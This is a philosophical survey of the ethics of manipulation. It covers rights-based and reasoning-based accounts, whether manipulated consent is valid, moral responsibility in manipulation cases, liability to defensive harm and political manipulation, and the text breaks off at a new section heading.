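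The two methods have to be alike in other respects. An interrogator might prefer the photograph because a prisoner who feels tricked will stop talking, or because officers who manipulate terrorists may go on to manipulate witnesses. Those are good reasons, but they concern the effects of manipulation. The non-manipulative alternative also mustn't be worse in some other way, as beating the terrorist until she talked would be.

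People will probably disagree about the terrorist. The test gives clearer results for Tonya, where honesty seems better, and for the feint, where it doesn't. Baron's position fits both results, but someone who thinks manipulation is always pro tanto wrong has to find something regrettable in the feint or deny that it is manipulation. However, Irving lied to Tonya, so perhaps we prefer the letter because we object to lying rather than to manipulation.

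### Gibert's Reductive View

Gibert develops this suspicion into a general theory. She argues against what she calls the Reasoning View, which holds that wrongful manipulation is wrong because it impairs or circumvents the target's practical reasoning, or influences it non-rationally. Many appeals to rational agency and autonomy are versions of this view. She looks for cases in which one person worsens another's reasoning without doing him much harm or infringing any familiar right, and asks whether the first person has done anything wrong.

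*Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer 2024), an unpublished reply to Gibert, discusses Gibert's cases in detail. In one, a saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the sweaters and ties. The high prices of the suits act as an anchor, so he pays more for a tie than if he had seen the ties first. Gibert thinks the saleswoman does nothing wrong. If Gibert is right, exploiting someone's bias for profit isn't enough to wrong them.

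In another case, a basketball player taunts her opponent for playing it safe, to get him to take foolish risks. She intends to make him reason badly, which is more than being indifferent to how well he reasons. If she doesn't wrong him, then even intending to spoil someone's reasoning can be innocent.

In Gibert's third case, a negotiator gets a hostage-taker to surrender by exploiting the man's fragile masculinity. Most people would agree that the negotiator acted rightly, but Gibert wants to show that there was no moral objection to the manipulation in the first place. Someone who breaks a promise in order to save lives may still owe the other person an apology, because the promise still counted. The negotiator owes the hostage-taker no apology, so Gibert infers that the negotiator had no duty not to manipulate him.

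Her Reductive View is that manipulation is wrong if, and only if, it infringes one of the target's other rights against interference, and that this infringement is what makes it wrong. For example, a negotiator may play to a businessman's ego, but may not dig up an embarrassing secret to make him too ashamed to bargain well. Both tactics impair the businessman's reasoning, but the second presumably infringes his right to privacy.

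Gibert is willing to call these rights "autonomy rights", but she doesn't mean rights not to lose one's autonomy. Someone who reads a woman's diary while she sleeps infringes her right to be left alone, even if he never affects her choices.

Noggle sets Gibert two challenges. She has to show that every clearly wrongful case of manipulation infringes some right, and we need independent reasons to believe in the rights she mentions. Iago's case is easy to explain this way because he lied. The case of the friend with the boxes is harder, because he told the woman nothing false and has every right to be disappointed. Gibert could deny that he wronged her, or she could say that people have a right not to have their refusals worn down. The first answer won't satisfy anyone who has been guilt-tripped, and the right in the second looks like just a right not to be manipulated in one particular way.

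Noggle also cites Massimo Renzo's *Manipulation and Practical Agency* (2025) as a critical discussion of Gibert's view. Renzo's explanation of why manipulation is wrong conflicts with hers. He argues that a manipulator turns the target's capacity to act for reasons against itself. If so, that is a wrong whether or not the manipulator also lies or invades anyone's privacy. Gibert can answer that the basketball player seems to do the same thing when she taunts her opponent. Renzo therefore needs to explain either what is wrong with the taunting or why the game removes the wrong.

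### Can the rules of a game remove the objection?

Parmer thinks the game does remove it. He argues that manipulation is "wrong by default", meaning that it always needs either an exception, which outweighs the objection, or an exemption, which removes the objection. This is close to Baron's position.

He first questions Gibert's intuitions. Some writers on negotiation think the parties should cooperate honestly, and one of them discusses doing someone a small favour so that he will feel indebted when the real bargaining starts. American judges can exclude relevant evidence that is likely to mislead a jury. Rugby players can be penalised for faking an injury, and people often criticise athletes for trash talk. So it isn't obvious that manipulation is innocent in negotiation, court and sport.

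This shows that Gibert can't assume agreement, but it doesn't refute her. People may object to a fake injury because it is a kind of fraud on the referee. Another of her cases is a lawyer who picks an expert witness partly because the witness is charming and has a family. Rules against misleading evidence don't obviously imply that the lawyer has wronged the jury.

Parmer's better reply is that a permissible act can belong to a kind that is normally wrong. Boxers may knock each other out, even though there is a general objection to knocking people out. The rules of boxing exempt them, and those rules serve a purpose by making the sport's pleasures and skills possible. Some defenders of adversarial trials argue similarly that if lawyers had to disclose whatever they found, they might investigate less, and courts would end up with less evidence. Parmer doesn't endorse this argument, but it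 illustrates how a competitive convention can be defended as serving everyone.

Gibert anticipates an appeal to conventions. She says that if the businessman, when he sat down to negotiate, gave up his right not to have his reasoning made worse, then any way of making it worse should be acceptable, including the use of his embarrassing secret. If he gave up only part of the right, somebody has to explain why he gave up exactly the part that leaves his other rights intact.

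Parmer replies that permissions often work like this. If he lets you into his house and you break down the door, he can complain about the damage but not about trespassing. Likewise, the businessman can complain that his rival invaded his privacy but not that she manipulated him.

This may concede more than Parmer needs to. Suppose a basketball player falsely tells her opponent that his son has been rushed to hospital, to break his concentration. He might complain that she lied, but feints also create false beliefs, and he doesn't object to those. He could more naturally say that he didn't agree to this kind of manipulation. A boxer hit below the belt makes the same sort of complaint. He agreed to some punches but not that one, and the rules of boxing explain the difference. A defender of the presumption can say that conventions permit some manipulation and forbid the rest.

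The saleswoman is harder to exempt. Basketball players know about trash talk and can answer back, whereas many customers have never heard of anchoring, and it is hard to think of a good that both customers and shops get from it. Parmer would treat her as he treats the business negotiators. It may be simpler to say that she does the customer a very small wrong. He would probably be a little annoyed if he found out why she had shown him the suits first, but not if the suits just happened to be by the door.

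### Did the hostage-taker lose his right?

Parmer answers the hostage case by comparing manipulation with arrest. Locking a person up is normally a serious wrong, but the police owe the hostage-taker no apology for it because he has forfeited his right to go free. So the fact that nobody owes him an apology for manipulating him doesn't show that manipulation is innocent in itself. Gibert asks why the hostage-taker should forfeit a right against having his reasoning made worse, rather than merely a right against having his immediate plan thwarted, and who gains permission to manipulate him. Parmer points out that the same questions apply to arrest. Nobody treats them as a reason to doubt that the police may arrest him.

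This reply seems right, and it applies to the interrogator too. If the terrorist has forfeited any right not to be manipulated, nothing counts against playing on her vanity, and he has no reason to prefer the photograph. But forfeiture may have limits. An attacker loses his right only against the force needed to stop him, so his victim shouldn't shoot him if a shove would do. Similarly, the terrorist may have lost her right only against manipulation that the interrogator *needs*. In that case, he should use the photograph if it would work as well, but if it wouldn't, he does her no wrong by manipulating her. So we can't always use the test of the honest alternative to tell whether an objection was outweighed or removed.

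### Molly, Sue and Tom

Gibert considers a case that seems to count against her view. Molly and her friend Sue both like Tom, who isn't tall. Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men. She hopes he will conclude that Sue isn't interested and go out with Molly instead. This looks like wrongful manipulation, even though Molly hasn't lied, threatened anyone or invaded Tom's privacy. Gibert answers that Tom has a right not to be misled.

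Parmer calls this answer ad hoc because Gibert introduces the right just when she needs it, without a general theory of rights against interference. He thinks she has to explain how misleading people can be forbidden while manipulating them is not, and why people so often complain about manipulation if it is never what wrongs them.

The charge is partly unfair. People had good reasons to believe in something like a right not to be misled long before anyone debated manipulation, because such a right helps explain what is wrong with fraud. Gibert can also explain the complaints. People complain about "cheating" at cards, on taxes and in marriage, and the word is useful even though the cheats have broken quite different obligations. "Manipulation" could work the same way.

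But a general right not to be misled makes sport hard for Gibert to explain. A feint is meant to mislead, so she has to say that footballers waive this right for feints but not for, say, lies about a player's family. She would then be relying on the kind of selective permission that she found mysterious in her opponents' arguments. If conventions can explain which ways of misleading are acceptable, they can also explain which ways of manipulating are.

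### A right against mental interference

Other philosophers have tried to describe the rights that Gibert leaves unspecified. In one example, a barista notices that a regular customer looks gloomy and secretly puts a mild antidepressant in his coffee. Another customer is wheezing, and she secretly gives him a mild asthma drug. Both drugs help, and they interfere with the customers' bodies to about the same degree. Yet giving the antidepressant seems worse, which suggests that people have a right over their minds as well as their bodies.

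In *The Right to Mental Autonomy*, Ratoff (2024) defines this right as a right to form attitudes in light of reasons. He interprets "reasons" generously, so that the smell of fresh bread is a reason to feel hungry. But he thinks a 1978 television advertisement in which beautiful people drink a diet cola probably infringes the right to the extent that it makes viewers want the cola without giving them a reason to. The singer does mention that a bottle has only one calorie, which is a reason to want it. Viewers might also have waived the right by choosing a channel they knew carried advertisements.

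Ratoff adds that the reasons must be *overt*. Suppose an online shop flashes a brand's name too briefly for customers to notice, and they come to prefer the brand because it feels familiar. Familiarity may be a reason to trust a product, since widely used products tend to be satisfactory. The shop would then be giving customers a reason, but they would still have a complaint, because the reason influenced them without their awareness.

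This explains what is wrong with hidden tampering, but it doesn't cover some of the clearest cases of manipulation. Ratoff says that telling someone you have dyed your hair doesn't infringe the right, even if it is untrue, because the listener consciously treats your word as a reason. Othello also consciously treats the handkerchief as a reason, so Iago doesn't seem to infringe the right. The friend with the boxes doesn't seem to infringe it either, because the friend's disappointment is obvious. Ratoff would have to appeal to another right to condemn Iago, which fits Gibert's idea that different manipulators infringe different rights.

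In another way, Ratoff's proposal is awkward for her. A right to form attitudes in light of reasons is nearly the Reasoning View restated as a right. The proposal also gives a different result about the saleswoman. The price of a suit doesn't seem to be a reason to pay more for a tie, so the saleswoman infringes the customer's right unless he waived it by entering the shop.

In *Protecting Minds*, Douglas (2026) gives two arguments for a similar right. The first is that it would explain why certain cases of influence seem wrong, and the second is that people who own themselves must own their minds. On his view, the right protects against some changes to a person's mental states that are caused by processes insensitive to the reasons for and against the change. Secretly drugging someone is the plainest example. He also includes loot boxes, which are packets of random prizes in computer games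 that can condition players to keep playing.

The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026) describes mental interference as a category of its own, alongside manipulation, coercion and persuasion, and limits the right against it to significant changes. Douglas may therefore be able to excuse the saleswoman, whose customer only becomes willing to pay a little more for a tie. In *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"* (2026), a short commentary on the book, he suggests that how wrong an interference is may depend on the importance of the mental state it affects. A belief may be important because many other beliefs rest on it, and an attachment to a friend who died long ago may be important just because the person treats it as important. He is unsure whether later effects make an interference worse, for example when a drug cheers someone up and that person then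 develops a passion for model trains.

### Is manipulation a normal part of a good life?

Gibert thinks manipulation is wrong only when it infringes another right. Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is bad in itself or even "typically bad", as he puts it in his 2025 book. He thinks it seems bad only because people judge it by its most extreme examples.

Cohen's point that no single wrong-making feature is present in every case of manipulation doesn't quite show that some manipulation isn't pro tanto wrong. Every case might still have some wrong-making feature, even if they don't all have the same one. For example, Iago deceives and the friend with the boxes applies pressure, and both may act wrongly. Cohen therefore needs at least one case of manipulation with no wrong-making feature.

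Cohen calls manipulation a "social lubricant" in ordinary life. A host who sees that a guest is shy might ask her to help with the salad so that she forgets to be nervous. Telling her that she had no reason to be nervous would make her more self-conscious. Cohen thinks people constantly use such methods to get past awkwardness and misunderstanding, and to cooperate where reasoning would fail or do harm. Since human relationships depend so heavily on these methods, he finds it implausible that manipulation is inherently bad.

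The objection that people can depend on something bad fails in the host's case. Surgery depends on cutting people open, and wounds are bad, so surgeons should avoid cutting patients if they could cure them equally well without it. But suppose the host could have relaxed his guest just as well by telling her frankly what he was doing. It is hard to see why that would have been better. Unlike the surgeon, he doesn't seem to be accepting a small evil for the sake of a larger good.

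### Do they mean the same thing by the word?

Cohen's opponents can approve of what the host did but deny that he manipulated anyone. On Noggle's account, for example, a manipulator has to lead the target into a mistake, and the guest who stops worrying about a harmless party hasn't made one. If both sides approve of what the host did and disagree only about whether to call it manipulation, they don't disagree about morality here.

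Cohen uses the word broadly because he thinks that to see an influence as manipulation is to see it as operating a person like a mechanism, and that this comes in degrees. An influence is more manipulative the more it gets into the target's head, exploits her weaknesses, escapes her notice, has effects she doesn't want or departs from what people expect in the situation. On this view, the host and Iago differ in degree, with no sharp line between them.

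People also use the word "manipulation" without criticism. Pilots manipulate controls, and the evolutionary psychologist David Buss and his colleagues use the term more or less as a synonym for influence. But in ordinary conversation the word is usually a criticism. If the guest's husband told her that the host had manipulated her, she would take this as an accusation, and would probably reject it when she heard about the salad.

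Both sides could be right, because Cohen uses "manipulation" somewhat as we use "touch", and his opponents use it as we use "hit". Touching people is a normal part of a good life, but there is a presumption against hitting them, even though a hit is a kind of touch and there is no exact point at which a pat becomes a slap. Cohen's examples show that much non-rational influence needs no excuse, but they don't rule out a presumption against the narrower range of acts people complain about when they say somebody manipulated them.

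Some disagreement remains even if everyone stops using the word "manipulation". Suppose a saleswoman arranges her shop so that customers misjudge what a tie is worth. Someone who thinks this is perfectly innocent has to explain why a customer who found out would feel that she had taken advantage of him. Someone who thinks it is slightly wrong has to explain why it is acceptable for him to bluff when he haggles with her over the price.

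## Do a manipulated person's consent and choices still count?

A customer who finds out why the saleswoman showed him the suits first may feel that she took advantage of him, but he can hardly accuse her of stealing the money he paid for the tie. He agreed to the price, and his agreement seems to count even if she manipulated him. Yet many medical ethicists hold that manipulation undermines a patient's consent.

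### What consent does

A person who consents changes what someone else may do. In *When Consent Doesn't Work*, Hyams (2011) explains this as a change in rights. A nurse who puts a needle in a patient's arm without asking infringes the patient's right to decide what happens to her body. If the patient agrees, she waives that right, and the nurse wrongs nobody by putting the needle in. Philosophers call consent "valid" when it has this effect.

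Consent does more than protect people from harm. O'Neil (2018), in *Consent in Clinical Research*, describes how doctors injected patients at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital with live cancer cells without telling them what the injections contained or that the purpose was purely scientific. The doctors argued that the patients didn't need to know because the risk was small. But the patients had a right to refuse even a harmless injection, and the doctors infringed it.

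If a manipulated person's consent is invalid, the manipulator may wrong her twice, first by manipulating her and then by doing something to her without her permission. If her consent is valid, she can complain only about how he got it.

### One volunteer and two signatures

Suppose Dr Lowe is studying high blood pressure and wants his patient Grace to give monthly blood samples. He explains accurately what this involves. Grace hates needles and is about to refuse when he tells her that few people are public-spirited enough to help, and that he could see at once she was different. She likes this description of herself and signs.

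Three months later, he asks her to try an experimental drug that may damage her kidneys. She hesitates. He tells her that someone with her blood pressure has a one-in-four chance of a stroke within ten years, though he knows the chance is closer to one in fifty. She is frightened and signs again.

The strictest position is that manipulation always invalidates consent. Merz (2023) comes close to this in *A response to Al et al. Trials 2023;24:233*. He was replying to researchers who had defended some use of well-known psychological techniques, such as framing the benefits and losses of taking part, to recruit people who aren't especially vulnerable. Merz calls this an affront to voluntariness.

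It is hard to believe that Grace's first signature had no effect, so that Lowe might as well have taken her blood while she slept. People flatter each other into lending bicycles or having sex, and nobody thinks this makes the flatterers thieves or rapists. Even so, it may well be a good rule that researchers should never flatter volunteers.

A more moderate position is that manipulation invalidates consent only when it changes the decision by altering something that matters to it, such as what the person thinks she is agreeing to. The flattery changed Grace's decision, but she still knew all about the needles, so her first signature still counts. The false statistic misled her about how much she needed treatment, so her second signature doesn't.

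If Grace would have tried the drug anyway, perhaps because her brother has the same condition, this position implies that her consent is valid because the lie made no difference. That is awkward, since she could still reasonably say that Lowe had no right to give her a risky drug after lying to her about why she needed it.

Perhaps, then, we should ask how the person who *receives* consent behaved. Hyams points out that people tend to think consent fails if the recipient deliberately hid or falsified information, but not if the mistake was the consenting person's own fault. Wanting to protect people from bad decisions can't explain this difference, since the source of a mistake doesn't change how good or bad the decision is. Hyams thinks consent fails in the first case because the recipient has violated the other person's rights.

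Suppose instead that Grace's neighbour invented the one-in-four figure to scare her, and that Lowe described the drug honestly and had no way of knowing what she had heard. Her decision depends on the same false belief as before. If we look only at her decision, her consent is invalid, and Lowe gives her the drug without permission, though nobody could blame him. Her consent is valid if we look at his conduct, and this answer seems better, at least until he learns of her mistake. He should then correct it before giving her another dose.

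But anyone who judges consent by the recipient's conduct has to decide which misconduct invalidates it. If any misconduct does, Lowe's flattery invalidates the first signature, and we return to the strictest position. If only rights violations do, the answer depends on whether flattery violates a right, which Gibert and her critics dispute.

The two approaches can also be combined. Bromwich and Millum discuss Tom Dougherty's claim that culpably deceiving someone into sex is seriously wrong whatever the deception is about. They accept the claim but think he confuses two requirements for valid consent. The person receiving consent must disclose things honestly, and the person giving it must understand what she is agreeing to. A lie can invalidate consent by breaking the first requirement, so Lowe's lie might invalidate Grace's consent even if she would have agreed anyway.

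### Wrongful manipulation, valid consent

Faden, Beauchamp and King, in their book on informed consent, place manipulation on a scale from persuasion to coercion. They argue that it invalidates consent if it is substantially controlling, but not otherwise. Mandava and Millum (2013), in *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants*, object that this doesn't tell us which manipulation is controlling enough.

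Mandava and Millum use coercion to work out when manipulation invalidates consent. A threat to splash someone's shoes with water wouldn't invalidate her consent, but a threat to shoot her would. They think a threat becomes controlling when we would no longer hold the person responsible for giving in, which is roughly when she has no reasonable alternative. For each kind of manipulation, they then ask whether the person receiving consent disclosed what he should have, whether the target understood what she was agreeing to, and whether she had a reasonable alternative.

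Consent based on deception about the decision itself usually fails to meet the requirements of both disclosure and understanding. Bill tells Anne that his bicycle is in perfect shape, and she pays him $100 for it. But the brakes don't work, and part of the gears falls off. Anne agreed to buy a working bicycle, so her consent doesn't cover the one she got.

Manipulators can also stir up a desire that the target would, on reflection, reject as a reason for acting. Suppose a man from the Hare Krishna movement gives a woman a flower and then asks for a donation. She has no interest in supporting the movement, but having taken the flower she feels bad about walking on, and she gives him money. Mandava and Millum think that he manipulated her but that her consent is valid, because she knew where her money was going and could have walked away. So she can't demand it back if she regrets the donation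 an hour later.

Lowe's flattery works much as the flower does, so Grace's first signature is valid and her second is not. But Mandava and Millum don't excuse the flattery, because they consider all manipulation pro tanto wrong. They would allow it in recruitment only if it leaves consent valid, the study is valuable enough and there is no better way to carry out the study. In part of northern Ghana, for example, researchers apparently can't work without the local chief's approval, and some people may then join a study just because they feel they ought to conform. Mandava and Millum think an important study could justify this. They are less forgiving of a doctor who gets patients to join a drug trial by making them wait outside his office and then receiving them from behind a desk in his white coat, since he could probably find volunteers honestly or do without them.

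Their claim that manipulation is always pro tanto wrong is weaker than it sounds, because they use the word only for influence that disrespects autonomy. Their claim about consent doesn't depend on this definition, so even someone who thinks the flower is harmless can agree that the donation is valid.

Mandava and Millum's distinction between deception and other manipulation is harder to defend in cases of fear. Suppose Lowe gives Grace the correct figure but then walks her slowly through a ward full of stroke patients. She may end up just as frightened as she was by the lie. They would presumably say that her consent is valid this time, because she knows the real odds and can reconsider them when she has calmed down. This is reasonable if she does calm down. But if she is too frightened to take the figure in, her consent is invalid because she doesn't understand her situation. So the degree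 of influence seems to matter, as Faden, Beauchamp and King thought.

Mandava and Millum also discuss manipulators who change the target's situation. Peter invites John to an expensive restaurant and deliberately leaves his wallet at home. When the bill comes, John doesn't want to make a fuss, so he pays for both. Mandava and Millum say John's consent is valid, because he understands what has happened and could pay his half and leave.

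In a case of Hyams's, a man pushes you down a hole, and you agree to pay him a million pounds to lower a rope. You understand the offer perfectly and would be foolish to refuse, but your agreement seems worthless. Unlike John, you can't leave, but a lack of alternatives isn't enough to invalidate consent. As O'Neil points out, a cancer patient may agree to chemotherapy only because she will otherwise die, and her consent is surely valid. Her doctor didn't give her cancer, whereas the man with the rope put you in the hole. So it matters both how few alternatives a person has and whether whoever receives their consent wrongly took the others away.

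John should be able to get his money back from Peter even if his consent was valid. The restaurant may keep the payment, but Peter owes John the price of the dinner because he tricked John into buying it.

### What this means for the autonomy explanation

If manipulation is wrong because it damages autonomy, it may seem strange that Grace's first signature counts. Giving consent is a way of governing one's own life, and Lowe interfered with how Grace gave hers. It seems that either Lowe damaged her autonomy and her consent is invalid, or her consent is valid and Lowe did nothing wrong.

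A defender of the explanation can answer that autonomy comes in degrees and that consent requires only enough of it. Lowe can make Grace's decision less autonomous without making it too defective to count, just as a careless mistake can lower a student's mark without making the student fail.

Autonomy is itself a reason not to set the standard for valid consent too high. If a person's consent were invalid whenever someone had charmed or pestered her, other people would have to investigate how she reached her decision before they could safely lend her money or operate on her. She would have less control over her life, because it would be harder for her to make agreements that others could act on.

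But the validity of consent doesn't depend only on how autonomous the choice was. Grace's decision to take the drug is equally misinformed whether Lowe or her neighbour lied to her, yet her consent may be valid in one case and not in the other. Validity also depends on what is fair between her and the person who relies on her consent. So manipulation doesn't always invalidate a person's consent, and she may have been wronged even when her consent is valid.

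The validity of consent may also come in degrees. Dougherty has argued that consent can make a wrong less serious without making the act permissible. This seems right about the second signature. Lowe wronged Grace by giving her the drug after lying to her, but he would have wronged her more by slipping it into her tea.

### Ordinary manipulation and total reprogramming

When a manipulated person's choices affect others, we also have to decide whether to blame that person. Philosophers who write about free will have discussed this at length, but mostly for what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "global manipulation", the reprogramming of all or most of a person's mental states, usually by supernatural powers, brain surgery or brainwashing. Iago's manipulation of Othello is different, because he makes Othello jealous without replacing his values.

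Derk Pereboom uses such reprogramming to argue against compatibilism, the view that people can be free and responsible even if the past and the laws of nature determine everything they do. In his four cases, a man called Plum kills someone for selfish reasons. Each time, Plum acts on desires he endorses and can respond to reasons, so he meets the conditions that compatibilists usually set for responsibility. The cases differ in what lies behind his choice:

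1. Neuroscientists control his reasoning from moment to moment.
2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly.
3. His family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
4. He had an ordinary upbringing in a world where earlier events determine everything.

Most people think Plum isn't responsible in the first case. Pereboom argues that no difference between one case and the next is important enough to make him responsible, so he isn't responsible in the last case either. In *Compatibilism, Manipulation, and the Hard-Line Reply*, Moore (2024) calls the manipulation argument the most powerful contemporary objection to compatibilism. Some compatibilists take a "hard line" and reply that Plum is responsible in every case, even when neuroscientists are controlling him. Others look for an important difference between the cases.

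Pereboom's argument can't show that manipulation gives Othello a special excuse. If it succeeds, then in a world where earlier events determine everything, nobody is responsible for what they do, manipulated or not. Looking for a difference between manipulation and ordinary causes is more useful, because it requires philosophers to explain why manipulation excuses people.

### Chuck and Sally

Alfred Mele describes two killers. Chuck enjoyed torturing animals as a boy but had some misgivings, so he freely set out to rid himself of those misgivings, and succeeded. He now stalks and kills a homeless man. Sally was one of the kindest people on Earth until last night, when a team of psychologists erased her values while she slept and gave her Chuck's. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George, finds that this fits her values perfectly, and kills him that afternoon.

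Chuck and Sally have similar values and reason about equally well, but many people think that only Chuck is responsible. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) compares two explanations. On "bypassing" views, Sally has an excuse because her new values bypassed her capacity to assess and control what she values, whereas Chuck used that capacity to make himself cruel. On "manipulator-focused" views, Sally has an excuse because she was subject to another person's will.

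Two further cases show how these explanations differ. Natalie is as kind as Sally was, but a freak electromagnetic storm changes her overnight in the same way, and she kills her neighbour. Ernie's values developed normally from birth, but a goddess called Diana created the zygote he grew from, knowing that it would lead him to perform a certain act thirty years later. Many people think that neither is fully responsible, but each explanation seems to apply to only one of them.

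| | Did something bypass the person's control over their values? | Was another person's will at work? |
|---|---|---|
| Sally | Yes | Yes |
| Natalie | Yes | No |
| Ernie | No | Yes |

De Marco and Cyr add cases that count against manipulator-focused views even when there is a manipulator. Suppose Sally also kills another neighbour, Henry, because he saw her disposing of George's body. The psychologists neither intended nor foresaw this. She seems no more responsible for Henry's death than for George's. But on Robyn Repko Waller's view, a manipulated person deserves less blame for an act if someone else intended it and intervened to bring it about. That reduces Sally's blame for killing George but not for killing Henry.

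Bypassing views deal easily with Henry's killing, because Sally acts on the same implanted values. But their supporters can't say that bypassing always excuses people. In another of Mele's cases, Carl has promised himself not to eat snacks for six months. About once a day, a manipulator uses subliminal messages to give him a resistible urge to snack, and he gives in about 5 per cent of the time. It would be odd if his responsibility for eating a biscuit depended on whether the urge came from the messages or from ordinary hunger. So supporters usually say that bypassing excuses someone only if it changes them more significantly than this.

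De Marco and Cyr conclude that every existing view has some implausible result. They claim that many other cases besides those like Natalie's favour bypassing views, but not that manipulator-focused views face more problems than bypassing views. Elsewhere, De Marco defends bypassing views against Xiaofei Liu's argument that cases like Natalie's favour rival views.

Bypassing views do little to excuse Othello, because he has the values he always had and uses his own judgement on the evidence in front of him. A manipulator-focused view looks more promising. Gideon Yaffe suggests that a manipulator limits his target's freedom by tracking how she responds to reasons and standing ready to correct her if she strays, which natural causes don't do. When Othello demands proof, Iago finds him some, so Othello has fewer ways out of his mistake than someone who was merely unlucky.

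But De Marco and Cyr point out that Sally would have just as good an excuse if the psychologists had died immediately after the operation. Othello would not seem any more to blame for the murder if Iago had died as soon as Othello believed him. Any excuse he has seems to come from the false belief. He would have had the same excuse if a maid had accidentally left the handkerchief in the wrong room.

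### Who should pay for a manipulated person's mistake?

In *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm*, Renzo (2021) accepts for the sake of argument that a manipulated person is as responsible as someone misled by accident, but argues that manipulation can still change what others may do to her in self-defence.

In his main example, Al dislikes Clint and gives Bianca overwhelming but false evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb. Bianca reasonably believes that she must kill Clint to save many innocent people. If Clint can defend himself only by killing either Al or Bianca, which of them may he kill? Renzo is asking who is *liable*, meaning whom Clint could harm in self-defence without wronging that person. His answer is what he calls the Pre-emption Principle. Al, rather than Bianca, is liable to bear at least some of the costs of what she does if:

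1. she acts on apparent reasons that don't match her actual reasons;
2. Al intentionally caused the mismatch by interfering with her deliberation; and
3. Al acted culpably or recklessly.

There is one proviso. Making Al bear the costs must achieve whatever justifies imposing them, which here is saving Clint's life.

Renzo defends the principle by arguing that Al has wronged Bianca as well as Clint. Al has led her to attack an innocent man, so he owes her protection from the consequences, even if he dies as a result. Clint should therefore direct his defence at Al. If an optical illusion had misled Bianca, or if Al had sincerely believed in the bomb, nobody would owe her this protection.

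One might object that we don't need the principle, because Al is obviously guiltier than Bianca. Renzo replies that Al's guilt towards Clint and what he owes Bianca are separate grounds for the same conclusion. To separate these grounds, he imagines that Al also has good but misleading evidence of a bomb. Al worries that Bianca won't act on this alone, so he falsely tells her that the explosion would kill someone she cares about. Both now pose the same threat to Clint on similar evidence, but Renzo suggests that Al should still bear the harm, because he manipulated her. Renzo admits that not everyone will agree.

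The principle protects Bianca only when Clint can save himself by harming Al. If Al is a hundred miles away, Renzo thinks Bianca is as liable as she would have been after an honest mistake. Debts often work the same way, though it may seem unfair for Bianca's liability to depend on where Al is, which has nothing to do with how she behaved. If a swindler tricks you into running up a bill, he owes you the money, but you must still pay the bill when he can't be found.

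Bianca also remains liable for anything she does that would have been unjustified even if Al's lie had been true. Suppose she could shoot Clint but throws a grenade instead, knowing that it will badly injure a bystander, Dan. Al must bear the harm involved in defending Clint, but Bianca is liable to bear the harm involved in defending Dan. Othello has very little protection under the same test. Even if Desdemona had been unfaithful, he would have had no right to kill her. Someone who burst into the bedroom could therefore kill him to save her, although Iago had manipulated him.

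### Is blame shared or shifted?

How much blame Othello deserves depends on what he did, what he knew and how well he could have judged the evidence. Iago's guilt doesn't reduce Othello's blame. If responsibility were a fixed amount divided among wrongdoers, a murderer could reduce his guilt by recruiting accomplices. Iago's lies may still give Othello a partial excuse by affecting what he knew.

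Costs are different, because if one person bears a cost, another may not have to. So Renzo can shift the cost of defending Clint from Bianca to Al without claiming that Al has taken over her responsibility. He likewise holds that someone who manipulates a person into buying a needlessly expensive insurance policy owes her the extra cost, though she may have to bear some of it if she negligently exposed herself to the manipulation.

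The consequences are less clear when the manipulator uses pressure. Suppose a man nags his sister for a week until she gives the police a false alibi for him. She knows it is false and that she shouldn't give it, so her beliefs about her reasons may be correct, and the Pre-emption Principle may not apply. She is to blame for lying, though perhaps a little less than if she had offered the alibi unasked. He is also to blame for the lie, and for wearing her down. If a court fines her, she can fairly ask him to help pay, though he can reasonably object that she could have refused.

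## What is wrong with manipulating a whole public?

When someone manipulates a voter, everybody else has to live with the result too. Suppose Governor Hart is running for re-election against a challenger called Cole. Cole's campaign sends 2 million of Hart's supporters a message saying that kidnappings by strangers have doubled under Hart. This is true, but the kidnappings rose from four to eight in a state of six million, and violent crime as a whole fell. If Cole sent the message to one anxious voter, most people would say he was manipulating her. Sending it to 2 million people might be the same wrong 2 million times over, or it might also wrong the public as a whole, including people who never see it.

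### A test for public messages

In 2024 Keith Dowding and Alexandra Oprea proposed a way of telling whether political influence is manipulative. They hold that someone avoids manipulation if, and only if, she meets two conditions:

1. She offers reasons that she herself thinks support the conclusion ("suitable reasons").
2. She intends to give relevant and truthful information, and doesn't hide anything important about her intentions ("testimonial honesty").

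The reasons a person offers don't have to settle the matter for her. A teetotaller can recommend a local brewery's beer over a big company's if she thinks that supporting local firms is a good reason to choose it. But James, who argued his cousin Jacques out of his faith to get Jacques's money, breaks the first condition because he doesn't think his arguments against God are a reason to die, even if he thinks they are sound.

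Cole's message violates both conditions. His staff know that four extra kidnappings among six million people are no reason to feel less safe, and they leave out that violent crime fell.

Some influences give people no reasons at all, so Dowding and Oprea add a hypothetical disclosure test. They imagine the influencer honestly explaining what she is doing and why. The more this would embarrass her, and the more manipulated her targets would feel on hearing it, the more manipulative the influence is. Cole would have to write, "We chose this figure because it will frighten you, although violent crime has fallen," and no campaign would send that.

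Suppose a government registers everyone as an organ donor unless they opt out. Its officials might say, "We have made you a donor because we want more organs for transplants, and because many people never get round to changing a default." They could state the first reason proudly, but the second would be more awkward because they would be admitting that they rely on inertia. If they sincerely think people should donate, Dowding and Oprea would call the policy only mildly manipulative. Singapore writes to citizens and permanent residents over 21 about its opt-out system. These letters arguably turn the default into an open recommendation.

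The test works less well on shameless people, who would disclose anything without embarrassment. The targets' reactions are also an uncertain guide, because someone who objects to organ donation may feel manipulated by a policy that her neighbour finds helpful.

Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, raises another difficulty for any account that depends on what the manipulator believes. Dozens of people may work on one advertisement. In the "Daisy" advertisement of 1964, a small child counts flowers just before a nuclear explosion, and a voice insinuates that Barry Goldwater would start a nuclear war. If the copywriter believed this and the producer didn't, it is unclear whose belief counts. We could go by the belief of whoever approved the advertisement, but then a campaign could avoid the charge of manipulation by leaving approval to its most gullible member. Yoldaş, in *When Does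 Influence Become Manipulation?*, argues that propaganda spread by algorithms is even harder for such accounts to handle, because it may have no identifiable author.

### How a tiny effect can decide an election

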